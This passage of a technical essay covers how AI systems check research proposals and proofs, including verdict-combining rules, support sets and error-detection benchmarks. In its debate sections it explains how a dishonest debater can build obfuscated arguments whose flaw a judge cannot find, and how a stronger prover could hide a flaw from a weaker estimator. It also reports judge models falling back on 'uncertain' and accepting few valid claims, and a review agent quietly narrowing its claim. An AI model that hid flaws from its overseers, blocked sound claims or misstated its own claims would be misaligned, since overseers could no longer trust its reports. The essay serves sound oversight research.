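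A separate verifier helps only if it doesn't fail in the same cases. Suppose it errs in 2 per cent of ordinary cases and half of misleading ones. Replacing the 9–0 vote with its verdict would then reduce the error rate from 24 to 14 per cent. If it instead erred in every misleading case, the error rate would rise to 26 per cent. A second check is therefore more useful if it draws on a different kind of evidence, such as a calculation or new data.

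Judges become less independent when they read each other's opinions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that one judge, gpt-oss, did its own checking when it saw only one side's statement. When it saw opening statements from both a proposer and a critic, it often relied on them instead of checking for itself, even when its verdict was right. Each judge should therefore give a verdict before seeing anyone else's.

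### Rules for combining verdicts

Suppose the judges give four assumptions of the liver proposal probabilities of 95, 90, 90 and 40 per cent. Common rules lead to very different conclusions:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Any failure rejects (below 50%) | Reject |
| Majority of assumptions | Accept, 3 to 1 |
| Weakest link | 40% |
| Product of the probabilities | 31% |
| Average score | 79% |
| "Uncertain" allowed (30% to 70%) | Unresolved until someone checks the fourth assumption |

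By the formula for the range, the probability that all four assumptions are true lies between 15 and 40 per cent. The weakest link, meaning the lowest of the four probabilities, is always the top of the range, so it is too optimistic unless the other assumptions fail only when the weakest one does. The product is right only if the assumptions are independent. The average, 79 per cent, is above the range and so can't be right, yet a graded review that averages marks for each part makes this mistake. Accepting a proposal because most of its assumptions are true is no better, since nineteen true assumptions can't compensate for a false one that the core claim needs.

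A majority makes more sense when several judges vote on the same assumption, but only if each judge is more likely than not to catch an error. In Akhter and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-14B found 31 per cent of the false pieces. If nine judges each had that detection rate and erred independently, a majority would catch only 11 per cent of false assumptions, while 96 per cent would draw an objection from at least one judge.

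This helps to explain why Huang and colleagues found that majority voting barely improved the checking of proofs, while rejecting a proof after any objection improved it steadily. Most readings of a faulty proof miss the error, so majority voting discards the one that found it. For a research proposal, where many errors are easy to fix, it is better to treat an objection as a reason to look again.

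Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, add this second look. A model rewrites a proof as separate modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and checks them one at a time. A further model call, the calibrator, then reads all the error reports and an instruction about how strict to be, and decides which objections count. It can ignore typos when someone wants to know whether a theorem is true, and report them when the author is about to publish.

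The whole process can run several times, and the proof passes only if every run accepts it. Extra runs can only add objections, so they catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. Users can balance these effects by adjusting the number of runs and the strictness setting. But the calibrator is a language model too, and if it tends to miss the same errors as the judges, it may dismiss the only correct objection.

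### Allowing "uncertain"

A judge that has to answer true or false will sometimes guess. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) argues for a third verdict, "uncertain", for cases where relevant evidence exists but doesn't settle the claim. It puts the burden of proof on the claim, so a substantive lack of evidence counts as "refute". This rule is reasonable for claims about scientific consensus, which should have evidence behind them, but not for new hypotheses.

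The third verdict, "uncertain", also complicates the combined result. If each assumption independently has a 10 per cent chance of an uncertain verdict, 88 per cent of proposals with 20 assumptions will contain at least one. Withholding judgement on all of those proposals would leave only 12 per cent with a result.

*Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, had a similar result. It tested whether a sequence of AI agents that propose, criticise and try to falsify scientific claims would let through fewer false ones. The tests used five leading models and covered biomedical claims, simulated statistical experiments and judgements of whether an idea was new.

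Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o fell back on "uncertain" and accepted far fewer valid claims. The benchmark's main measure was the false discovery rate, the share of accepted claims that are false. This rate was undefined in many conditions because the system accepted no claims, which makes the calculation zero divided by zero. A measure based only on accepted claims can't distinguish a careful checker from one that never gives a definite verdict, so an evaluation should also report how many claims received one.

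GPT-5.4 had the opposite bias, calling nearly all claims valid, and its false discovery rate was 0.75. Because it accepted almost everything, this rate is close to the share of false claims in the test, so its verdicts added very little information. Repeated self-refinement, in which a model revises its own work, increased false discoveries for all five models. The benchmark's developers conclude that changing the pipeline alone can't remove these biases, but their results support a narrower conclusion, that the same pipeline can make one model too cautious and another too permissive. Anyone who changes the model in a checker therefore needs to test the combined verdict again.

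### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the first table, twenty assumptions that are each 95 per cent likely to be true could have no chance of all being true. Barnes and Christiano found that people can deliberately construct arguments with this property, and called them obfuscated arguments. Everyone may know that the conclusion is false, and so that some step is wrong, but nobody can say which.

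They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number published as a challenge to code-breakers. A quick test proves that it has factors other than 1 and itself, but finding them is far too hard for any known method on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no such factors by arguing that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of these statements must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be well on the way to factorising the number. If the judge asks for more detail, the dishonest debater divides each range again.

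The same trick works in general logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater chooses an unrelated statement A that has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". The first assertion is wrong if A is false and the second is wrong if A is true, so exactly one is wrong, but each seems to have a 50 per cent chance of being true. The debater can then defend each assertion with two more in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, each 99.9 per cent likely to be true, and one of them is certainly false. Someone who checked 100 at random would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding it.

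Barnes and Christiano met the problem in debates on physics questions about icebergs, trains and a ball on a string. The honest arguments were hard to tell from the obfuscated ones because both were long and depended on many steps. In one honest argument, the biggest disagreement over any final step was between probabilities of about 100 and 96 per cent, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident to choose the right side.

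They concluded that an argument deserves trust if it is short enough for a checker to find a single flaw, or if it still holds despite several. Deep verification can meet the first condition by checking every assumption, if its judges can tell whether each one is true. But an AI system may produce an obfuscated argument without intending to deceive. If it keeps revising a proposal until every statement seems plausible, it may remove the obvious errors and leave the ones no judge can find.

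### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a debater to defeat an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw. One AI system, the prover, answers a question and splits its argument into subclaims. Another, the estimator, assigns a probability to each subclaim and to each combination of them. It can therefore report that each of twenty subclaims is 95 per cent likely and that exactly one is false, which it couldn't do by judging each subclaim separately.

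The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. It splits that subclaim, and the process repeats until a person can judge what remains. In each round, the prover gains points if the estimate was wrong in the direction it predicted and loses points if it was wrong in the other direction.

Suppose one of twenty subclaims is false, neither side knows which, and the estimator gives each a probability of 0.95. The prover picks one and says that 0.95 is too low. If the two sides could learn the truth immediately, the prover would gain 0.05 in the 95 per cent of cases where the subclaim is true and lose 0.95 in the other 5 per cent. The average gain is zero, so the prover can't profit from hiding a flaw that it can't find itself.

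An honest prover must also be able to win, which requires two conditions. First, the prover must be able to answer every subclaim correctly. Second, the argument must be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, where ρ (rho) is a fixed number. The smaller ρ is, the more stable the argument.

For example, suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, no matter how the errors are correlated. An argument that needs all twenty of its assumptions has a ρ of 20, so if each assumption has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion's chance of being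 wrong could be as high as 100 per cent.

If the conditions hold, an honest prover can expect a reward of at least (1/ρ)^(d + 1), where d is the number of rounds. A good estimator can limit a prover that is right half the time to about half that reward, so training should favour the right answer. The minimum reward for an honest prover becomes tiny when ρ is large. Over three rounds, it is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/160,000 when ρ is 20.

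The guarantee is therefore weakest for arguments in which errors accumulate, which are the ones that most need it. Barnes pointed out, in a comment on the plain-language account in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), that the stability condition excluded all such arguments, such as a proof that needs every step. She also thought that the protocol didn't solve the examples in her original post. The protocol prevents a dishonest prover from winning, but it may reject a correct argument that depends on a long chain of steps.

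Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, the current paper's last three authors, found an error in the original main theorem and fixed it with a new definition of stability, which appears in the July 2026 version. Arguments that need every step now qualify in principle, but their ρ equals the number of subclaims, so the protocol has no real advantage over picking subclaims at random.

A proposal is more stable if it has several separate lines of evidence. The case for the liver drug might rest on mice bred without R, on human cells in a dish, and on the medical records of patients who already take the drug. If any two of these are enough, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 7.5 per cent chance of losing its support. If all three are needed, that chance is at most 15 per cent. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that enough independent evidence always makes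 a stable argument possible, but they leave open how often researchers can find such evidence and whether a judge can tell that it is independent.

The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure in its proof needs the right answers, so nobody can use it to build one. The estimator's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, which limits the protocol to a few at a time. Irving notes in the comments that the prover and estimator need similar knowledge and ability, because a stronger prover could hide a flaw from a weaker estimator.

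Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train both the prover and the estimator on reading-comprehension questions, using Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The estimator's probabilities did not become reliably more accurate, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way language models learn, and say that it doesn't refute the theory. But they used very small models and short debates, and included no deliberately obfuscated arguments, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the protocol would work with the models of late 2026.

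## When a wrong assumption is fatal

The same false assumption can be fatal to one claim and harmless to another. If two weeks is too short for collagen to change, the claim that the liver drug slows scarring can still be true, but a claim that the drug produces a measurable benefit within two weeks would fail. The checker therefore has to know the exact core claim before judging how serious an error is.

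Whether a flaw is fatal can depend on how the claim is worded, as a recent result in mathematics shows. Connes's rigidity conjecture says that an infinite group of a certain kind can be identified from its von Neumann algebra. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science* presented an AI model's proof that infinitely many different groups share the same algebra, which disproves the conjecture. A mathematician named Zhou, working separately from OpenAI but with help from one of its public models, constructed a single pair of such groups. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, point out that if OpenAI's proof had a flaw, the conjecture would still be false because of Zhou's pair, but the claim about infinitely many groups would lose its support.

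### Support sets

A support set is a set of assumptions that together are enough to support the core claim. Suppose the core claim of the liver proposal is that a dose patients can tolerate slows liver scarring, and that the proposal uses four assumptions:

- (a) A tolerable dose blocks R in the liver.
- (b) The scar-forming cells carry R.
- (c) Blocking R on these cells slows scarring.
- (d) People born without a working R develop liver scars more slowly.

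Assumptions a, b and c form one argument, based on the biology of the cells. Assumptions a and d form another, based on human genetics, if we ignore the difference between lacking R from birth and blocking it later. The support sets are therefore {a, b, c} and {a, d}.

| False assumptions | Support set that remains | Does the claim lose all its support? |
|---|---|---|
| a | None | Yes |
| b | {a, d} | No |
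| d | {a, b, c} | No |
| b and c | {a, d} | No |
| b and d | None | Yes |

Only a is fundamental, because it's the only assumption in both sets. A checker that tested each assumption separately would correctly report that b and d are not fundamental, but might then pass a proposal in which both are false. It must also test combinations. A bad link also invalidates a support set.

The second argument makes the proposal considerably safer. If each assumption independently has a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that at least one support set is intact is 0.9 × (1 − 0.19 × 0.1), or 88 per cent, where 0.19 is the chance that b or c is false and 0.1 is the chance that d is false. If the claim needed all four assumptions, the chance that it was supported would be 66 per cent.

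The idea goes back to the assumption-based truth maintenance system, a program that the computer scientist Johan de Kleer described in 1986. It records the reasons for each conclusion a reasoning system draws by storing the smallest sets of assumptions from which the conclusion follows. When some assumptions turn out to contradict one another, the program deletes every set that contains all of them, without having to work out which one is false. For example, if a new study showed that b and c can't both be true, the program would delete {a, b, c} and keep {a, d}.

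De Kleer's program receives its rules of inference from another program, but a language model checking a proposal has to find the support sets in prose. If it overlooks the genetic argument, it will wrongly call b fatal. It can also make the opposite mistake and count a weak argument as a support set. If d rested on three patients in one family, it would hardly be enough to rescue the proposal, and the checker should say so before relying on d.

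### Unsupported claims and false ones

When a conclusion has no sets of assumptions left to support it, de Kleer's program no longer treats it as true, but doesn't mark it as false. A reader of a failed proposal should do the same. Suppose one in fifty existing drugs would slow liver scarring. If assumption a turns out to be false and there is no other evidence about the proposed drug, the chance that it works falls back to about 2 per cent. Showing that it doesn't work would take evidence against the drug itself, such as a large trial in which treated and untreated patients scarred at the same rate.

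If a system records a hypothesis as refuted when it was only unsupported, nobody will return to it when a better argument appears. If the record instead said "no remaining support, because a tolerable dose doesn't reach the liver", a later researcher would know that a new way of delivering the drug might be worth trying.

### Testing one assumption

To find out whether an error is fatal, the checker first writes down the core claim and then removes the doubtful assumption. If another set of assumptions still supports the claim, the error isn't fatal, although the claim is now less secure.

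If no support for the claim remains without the assumption, the checker supposes the opposite is true to see whether the error only removes support or also counts against the claim. For example, if the scar-forming cells don't carry R, the drug might still work through neighbouring cells. If blocking R doesn't affect scarring, the drug would have to work without R, so the claim is much less likely to be true.

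The next step is to look for a true statement that can replace the false assumption in the argument. For example, immune cells in the liver might carry R and signal the scar-forming cells to make collagen. A replacement needs the same evidence as any other assumption. Language models easily produce plausible alternatives, and a checker that accepted them without evidence would never find a fatal error.

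The core claim then survives intact, survives in a weaker form, or fails. If only a weaker form survives, the error is still fatal to the original claim. The weaker claim might be worth its own proposal, but it has different assumptions, which need to be checked afresh.

Which assumptions to test first is a separate question. In an example published by Gottweis and colleagues, Co-Scientist's Meta-review agent recommends testing assumptions in the order of the proposed mechanism, since later steps may not matter if the early ones fail. This makes sense for a single chain of reasoning, but it could end the liver project too soon, because the genetic argument does not depend on b.

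Even for a single chain, testing the steps in the order they occur in the mechanism isn't always fastest. Suppose the first step takes six months to test and has a 10 per cent chance of being false, while the second takes one month and has a 30 per cent chance. Testing them in order takes 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 6.9 months on average, because the second test is needed only if the first step passes. Starting with the second takes 1 + 0.7 × 6 = 5.2 months on average.

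### A wrong mechanism, a wrong dose and a missing control

The hypothesis in Co-Scientist's KIRA6 proposal is that KIRA6 will selectively slow the growth of leukaemia cells by inhibiting IRE1α. This combines three claims: that the drug slows the cells' growth, that it does so by inhibiting IRE1α, and that it spares healthy cells.

Suppose the mechanism is wrong, and blocking IRE1α doesn't harm leukaemia cells. The proposal mentions that inhibiting another protein, IRAK1, might kill the cells directly. If so, KIRA6 could still slow the cells, but the hypothesis would have failed because it names IRE1α. That error would be fatal to a biologist's study of IRE1α, though it might not matter to a doctor looking for a drug.

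The replacement assumption must also support every claim that the old one supported, including the claim that KIRA6 will spare healthy cells. The proposal expects this because leukaemia cells are already under heavy stress from making so much protein, and blocking IRE1α would add to that stress. That reasoning doesn't automatically apply to IRAK1, which leaves a gap in the argument.

A wrong dose is usually easier to repair. The plan is to test concentrations from 100 nanomolar to 10 micromolar. If KIRA6 halved cell growth only at 30 micromolar, the experiment would probably show too little effect, and the researchers might wrongly give up on the drug. Adding higher concentrations would fix this, and the hypothesis would stand because it doesn't specify a concentration. But if patients could never tolerate enough KIRA6 to reach 30 micromolar, a claim that the drug could treat leukaemia would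 fail.

A missing control can ruin an experiment without making the hypothesis any less likely. The plan includes bone marrow cells from people without leukaemia as a control. Without them, the researchers couldn't tell a selective drug from one that poisons every cell, since both would kill the leukaemia cells. The experiment could then no longer test the part of the hypothesis about healthy cells.

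The plan lacks a control for the mechanism. The researchers would measure whether KIRA6 blocks IRE1α, but they would not test it on cells without IRE1α. If KIRA6 killed those cells just as well, blocking IRE1α could not be how it kills. Without this control, the researchers might see KIRA6 block IRE1α and kill the leukaemia cells, and conclude that blocking IRE1α killed them. The control would take one line to add to the plan now, but adding it after the results are in would mean repeating much of the work.

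### Reparixin: a fair repair or a retreat?

These distinctions help with a harder case, the proposal to treat AML with reparixin. The Reflection agent asked itself why blocking CXCR1 and CXCR2 should be enough. It wrote that this would "not necessarily" be enough in every case and that drug combinations "will ultimately be necessary for many patients". But it kept the proposal, on the grounds that the planned studies would test the question and identify the patients most likely to benefit.

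Whether this was reasonable depends on the core claim, and the published example is compatible with at least three.

| Possible core claim | Must blocking the receptors be enough by itself? | Effect of the agent's concession |
|---|---|---|
| Reparixin slows the growth of AML cells in a dish | Only to slow these cells | None |
| Reparixin alone is an effective treatment for most patients | Yes | Probably fatal |
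| Reparixin helps some patients, alone or with other drugs | No | None |

If the proposal had promised an effective treatment for most patients, the agent weakened its claim without saying so, but if the proposal had claimed from the start only that reparixin would help some patients, it needed no repair.

The research goal suggests the first claim. The scientist had asked for an existing drug that slows the growth of AML cell lines, particularly MOLM-13, with little harm to healthy cells. A drug can do that without curing patients, so the agent was right that its own question wasn't fatal to the proposal.

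But by defending a claim about patients, the agent weakened the case for the experiment the scientist wanted to run. It argued that reparixin would work by disrupting the tumour's surroundings, because the two receptors help recruit immune cells that protect the leukaemia. A dish of MOLM-13 cells contains no such immune cells. The agent came close to noticing this when it wrote that ordinary tests of cell killing might not fully capture the effect. A direct effect on the leukaemia cells would still support the scientist's claim, but the agent gave no evidence of one.

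The agent had said that the assumption was probably false for many patients, not just that it was unverified. The promised experiment can measure how many, but planning it doesn't support the claim that the drug is enough for most patients.

Stating the core claim precisely before the review would prevent most of this confusion. The scientist could write, for example, that reparixin at 10 micromolar or less will halve the growth of MOLM-13 cells while reducing the growth of healthy bone marrow cells by less than a tenth. The reviewer would then know which assumptions matter, and the scientist would know which results count as failure. Under the looser claim, hardly any result would count against the idea. Success with reparixin alone would confirm it, success only in combination would show that reparixin prepares cells for other drugs, and success in a few patients would show the value of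 selecting patients.

Narrowing a claim can be honest. In the same set of examples, the Meta-review agent warns against calling a mechanism the "key switch" for ALS without strong evidence, and recommends calling it a significant contributing factor and then testing whether the disease requires it. But a system that rewards proposals for surviving review tends to drift towards claims that are hard to refute. The remedy is to keep the original claim on record, mark it as failed, and check the narrower one from scratch. For instance, "Reparixin makes other drugs work better" assumes that the combination works better than the other drug alone, which the first review had no reason to check.

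### Severity scales for proofs

People who check mathematical proofs with AI already grade errors by severity. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang used Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and their verifier sorted errors into two kinds. A critical error is a false statement or invalid inference that breaks the chain of reasoning. The verifier stops checking the steps that depend on it but still checks any separate parts of the proof. A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be right but whose argument is incomplete. The verifier notes the gap, assumes the conclusion is true and continues checking.

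DeepSeekMath-V2, a Chinese model released in November 2025, grades proofs with three scores. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or missing details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal logical error or a critical gap gets 0.

Sienicki and Sienicki needed finer categories for their review of 18 assessments of OpenAI's ten results. They separated gaps that leave a necessary step unjustified from omissions that a reader can fill without changing the claim. They also had a category for steps that nobody had checked closely enough to judge.

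| What the checker finds | Huang and Yang | DeepSeekMath-V2 | Sienicki and Sienicki |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false step that breaks the proof | Critical error | 0 | Confirmed error |
| A necessary step without enough justification | Justification gap | 0 or 0.5 | Unresolved gap |
| A missing detail that a reader can recover | Justification gap | 0.5 | Expository omission |
| Too little checking to tell | No category | No category | Verification incomplete |

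The last row describes the check instead of the proof, and it's easy to overlook. Two reviewers of OpenAI's proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which concerns the size of certain convex shapes, found no confirmed error. One asked for minor revisions and the other for major ones, because parts of the analysis were too compressed to verify. Sienicki and Sienicki rightly object to averaging the two recommendations. A score of 0.5 might mean that a proof is sound but missing a detail, or that one checker was satisfied and another couldn't follow the proof.

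None of these scales measures whether the claim still holds once the error is corrected. The wrong factorisation that Bastounis and colleagues gave to ChatGPT is a critical error on Huang and Yang's scale, but correcting it repaired the proof of a true theorem. A justification gap, however, can be fatal. The liver proposal's missing premise about collagen breakdown seems like a gap that one sentence would fill, but it is fatal if measurements show that breakdown has fallen as much as production.

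A review of a proposal should therefore record separately how badly the error damages the argument and what happens to the core claim. The second judgement usually takes longer because the checker has to look for a repair before giving up on the claim.

### Errors that people repaired

A wrong assumption can often be repaired by adding a condition. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes an AI system that helped a cryptography researcher translate a published argument into Lean. The argument, about a measure of cryptographic strength called the branch number of a matrix, assumed that certain sets had a smallest member, but for some parameters those sets were empty. The Lean version states the conditions that rule this out, and the published paper's key claim survived. The work took two days and about 2,000 lines of code.

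*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports an error in a published proof by human mathematicians. The printed theorem says that a certain test is sound whenever a parameter k is at least m × d, where m and d are also parameters. That condition was a typographical error, and a later stage of the proof needs k to be at least 400 × m × d. With m = 10 and d = 5, the printed theorem covers every k from 50 upwards, but the corrected proof covers only k from 20,000 upwards. The proof doesn't establish the theorem for the values in between, though the theorem may still be true for them.

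Strictly, the error was fatal to the printed theorem, because the repair changed one of its conditions. But it would be silly to call the error fatal to the whole work, since the test is still sound, with the same error formula, once k is large enough. A core claim should therefore include only what its author would be unwilling to give up. Most readers would include the test's soundness for some usable range of k, but not the exact starting point of m × d.

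The correction still weakens the error bound for anyone who relied on a small k. The printed bound includes the factor k²m⁴, which becomes 160,000 times larger when k rises from the smallest value allowed by the printed condition to the smallest allowed by the corrected one. The team later proved a stronger bound in which the corresponding factor grows only with the fourth root of k, so the same change multiplies it by about 4.5.

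If a claim has two proofs, one can also support it while someone repairs the other. *The replica symmetric solution for hypergraph independent sets in the critical regime* (2026) describes an example. The mathematicians had a long technical proof of one of their theorems, which seemed complete, and then found a simpler one. While writing out the simpler proof, they found a mistake in how it compared two quantities. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, helped them find a fix that introduced intermediate processes between the two.

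The theorem itself was never in much doubt, because the older proof supported it independently. But the mathematicians had to change the statement of another theorem in the paper to fit the fix, though its proof stayed essentially the same. Anyone who repairs one part of an argument should check what else depended on the old version, even if the repair looks local.

### An objection that was itself wrong

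The most instructive case in Sienicki and Sienicki's audit is an apparent error that turned out not to be one. It concerns OpenAI's theorem about games in which a referee questions two players who can't communicate but share entangled quantum particles. Under the theorem, if even the best strategy sometimes loses, the chance of winning all n copies of the game played at once falls exponentially as n grows.

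One lemma in the proof picks out a small group of rounds. Suppose the players have a 1 per cent chance of winning all of several hundred rounds. We want a group for which, if the players win every round in it, their average chance of losing a remaining round is at most 10 per cent. While the average is higher, at least one remaining round has a losing chance above 10 per cent, so we add that round to the group. Each addition reduces the chance of winning the whole group by more than a tenth. That chance can't fall below 1 per cent, because winning every round includes winning these. Since 0.9 to the power of 44 is less than 0.01, the process stops after at most 43 additions.

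In the manuscript, a bar over a symbol marks the chance of losing a round. An early audit, in which Sienicki and Sienicki took part, used text extracted from the PDF by software that had dropped the bar, so the condition seemed to be about the chance of winning. Under that reading the argument fails, because adding a round that the players almost always win barely reduces their chance of winning the group, so nothing limits the group's size. The auditors reasoned correctly about the altered formula and reported a reversed condition, but withdrew the objection when they saw the typeset page.

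If the lemma had been false, the error would have affected more than OpenAI's proof. *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three* (2026) strengthens OpenAI's theorem and assumes three lemmas from its proof, including this one. It replaces the method that lets the two players prepare nearly the same quantum state without communicating. The claim of exponential decay therefore has two support sets, which share the three lemmas but use different methods of preparing the state. A flaw in OpenAI's method would no longer be fatal to the claim, but a flaw in any of the shared lemmas would invalidate both proofs unless someone could repair it.

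The stronger theorem also shows how a claim can survive in a weaker form. Let ε be the amount by which the best chance of winning a single game falls short of 1. For a fixed set of possible answers, OpenAI's proof guarantees a given reduction in the chance of winning after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε¹³. The newer proof lowers this to 1/ε³, partly through an extra estimate about players who nearly always win. Without that estimate, the new method would still give 1/ε⁵. If ε is 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, OpenAI's proof needs 10¹³ rounds, the newer proof needs 1,000, and the newer proof without the estimate needs 100,000. If the estimate were wrong, the error would be fatal to the claim in the newer paper's title, but the method would still prove that the chance of winning decays exponentially.

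A bar missing from the printed formula would have been a much smaller problem than a false lemma, because restoring it would have repaired the formula without changing any claim. Every proof of the theorem depends on that lemma, but an error in a fundamental assumption can still take only a minute to fix. Before calling such an error fatal, the checker should look at the original document, especially when the objection depends on a sign, a bar or an index.

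### A claim with few replacements

A bug in a cryptography preprint left much less room for repair. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), a collection of case studies separate from the MXene work, describes how Gemini helped detect it. In the preprint, Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev claimed to have constructed a SNARG, a short proof that anyone can check quickly without exchanging messages with the prover. Their construction was meant to cover all of NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. It was also meant to rely on a single unproved assumption, that a problem called learning with errors is extremely hard to solve. Cryptographers believe this assumption holds even against quantum computers.

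The new claim was that SNARGs can be built assuming only learning with errors. Other constructions rely on something else. Some treat a hash function, which scrambles data, as if it were perfectly random. Others depend on assumptions that no experiment could refute, or on a much heavier tool called indistinguishability obfuscation. They all support the weaker claim that SNARGs are possible under some assumption, but using one to replace a broken step would abandon the new claim. A bug in the proof is therefore fatal to that claim unless someone can fix it without adding another assumption.

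The theorem about k was still useful after the correction narrowed its range, but the SNARG's whole achievement was the assumption it used. The more a core claim depends on assuming little, the fewer replacements there are for a failed step.

### Small errors that later decisions depend on

An error can also become more serious after it is made. Sy Mukherjee's *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (2026) describes an AI chemistry agent that made a small mistake while checking whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile ducts, then kept going. Mukherjee worries that an early error like this can affect which tools an agent uses next, what evidence it relies on and what it decides.

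Suppose an agent wrongly records in a table that a molecule has no known effect on the liver. At first, looking the molecule up again would fix the error. The agent then ranks the molecule above a safer one, drops the safer one, and plans an animal study without liver tests. Nothing depended on the entry when the agent recorded it, but it now belongs to every support set for the claim that this molecule is the best candidate.

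A checker that judged the error only when the agent made it would call it minor. The agent should record which assumptions each decision used, as de Kleer's program does for conclusions. When an entry in the table changes, the agent should find every decision that depends on it. Someone would then have to rerun the comparison with both molecules and plan the study again, because correcting the table wouldn't bring back the safer molecule or add liver tests to the study.

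## How many errors these checks catch

Nobody has published a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for deep verification. The closest evidence comes from Google's tests of Co-Scientist's other reviews and from tests of other AI checkers on papers, proposals and laboratory protocols with known errors.

### Co-Scientist's own tests

Developers test what a component contributes by running a system with and without it, which is called an ablation. Gottweis and colleagues report ablations of web search and of several of Co-Scientist's agents, but none that switched off deep verification and left the other reviews running.

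The most relevant ablation measured how well the Reflection agent's full reviews separate correct ideas from incorrect ones. The researchers used two sets of problems. The first was GPQA, which contains very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. An idea counts as correct if it leads to the right option. In the second set, Co-Scientist had to rediscover a hypothesis from each of 200 recent biology preprints, and the researchers filtered its search results to keep the answer out. They also tested the tournament review, which adds feedback from earlier reviews.

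| Problems | Ideas reviewed | AUC, full review | AUC, with feedback from past reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1,680 | 0.629 | 0.634 |
| Recent papers | 600 | 0.521 | 0.597 |

An AUC of 0.629 means a correct idea got a higher score than an incorrect one about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On the recent papers, which are more like real proposals, the full reviews were barely better than guessing. Feedback helped more on those papers than on GPQA, but the researchers give no margin of error for either gain, and the GPQA gain is too small to matter.

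These figures may slightly understate how well the reviews work. The comparison covered only ideas that had received both kinds of review, and Co-Scientist reserves the tournament review for promising, highly ranked ideas. Bad ideas are harder to find among those that have already won several debates than among all the ideas the system produces. The reviews also ran on an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

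Web search raised the Reflection agent's average correctness score for ideas taken from published papers from 7.4 to 8.46 out of 10, but this doesn't show that the agent got better at catching errors. The researchers counted all of those ideas as correct, so an agent that gave every idea a 10 would have scored higher than both versions. The search also had no date limit, so the agent could have found the paper an idea came from. On GPQA, where many of the ideas were wrong, search raised the AUC only from 0.643 to 0.651.

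Co-Scientist leaves non-fundamental errors for the Evolution agent to fix, and there is also little evidence that this step works. On GPQA, the best refined idea was right 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 70.9 per cent for the best unrefined idea. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 11.

Co-Scientist's successes in the laboratory don't show how well its checker finds errors. In the leukaemia project, an expert spent about three hours choosing which candidates to test, and specialists made similar choices in the other two projects. Researchers therefore tested only ideas that had passed both the automatic reviews and a human one. If a system writes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 would work, and its checker discards half of them at random, about 25 good proposals survive. An expert who recognises five of them will report five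 successes, even though the checker can't tell good proposals from bad ones.

An experiment also tests a proposal's outcome rather than its assumptions. Gottweis and colleagues tried seven drug combinations that Co-Scientist had suggested for leukaemia. Five worked clearly better than expected from the drugs' separate effects in one cell line, MOLM-13, and three did in another, KG-1a. A combination can succeed even if the proposal was wrong about why it would work, and it can fail even if every assumption that anyone could have looked up beforehand was true.

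### Planted errors in finished papers

To measure a detection rate, researchers need to know where the errors are, and the simplest way is to insert them. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to insert 713 errors into papers from a leading machine-learning conference. Each error invalidates one of the paper's main claims, so it is close to fatal. Five models then ranked the passages most likely to contain an error.

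| Model | Error among the first 3 passages | Error among the first 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

Even the best model missed three errors in five. Every paper in the test had a planted error, so the test gives no false-alarm rate, but if a model lists ten suspicious passages for one planted error, most of them will be unrelated to it. Some of those might be real mistakes that were already in the paper, which the scoring would not credit.

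Xi and colleagues also describe a 2023 experiment by Liu and Shah, in which GPT-4 read 13 papers with planted errors. It did badly when asked to review each paper as a whole, but better when asked specifically to look for errors. So when checking a proposal assumption by assumption works better than judging it as a whole, part of the gain may come from the instruction to look for errors rather than the splitting.

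Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They took 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, and made four copies of each. They kept one copy clean as a control and added four errors to each of the other three: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a more general kind, such as a method that doesn't match the results. One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so the total was 357 errors.

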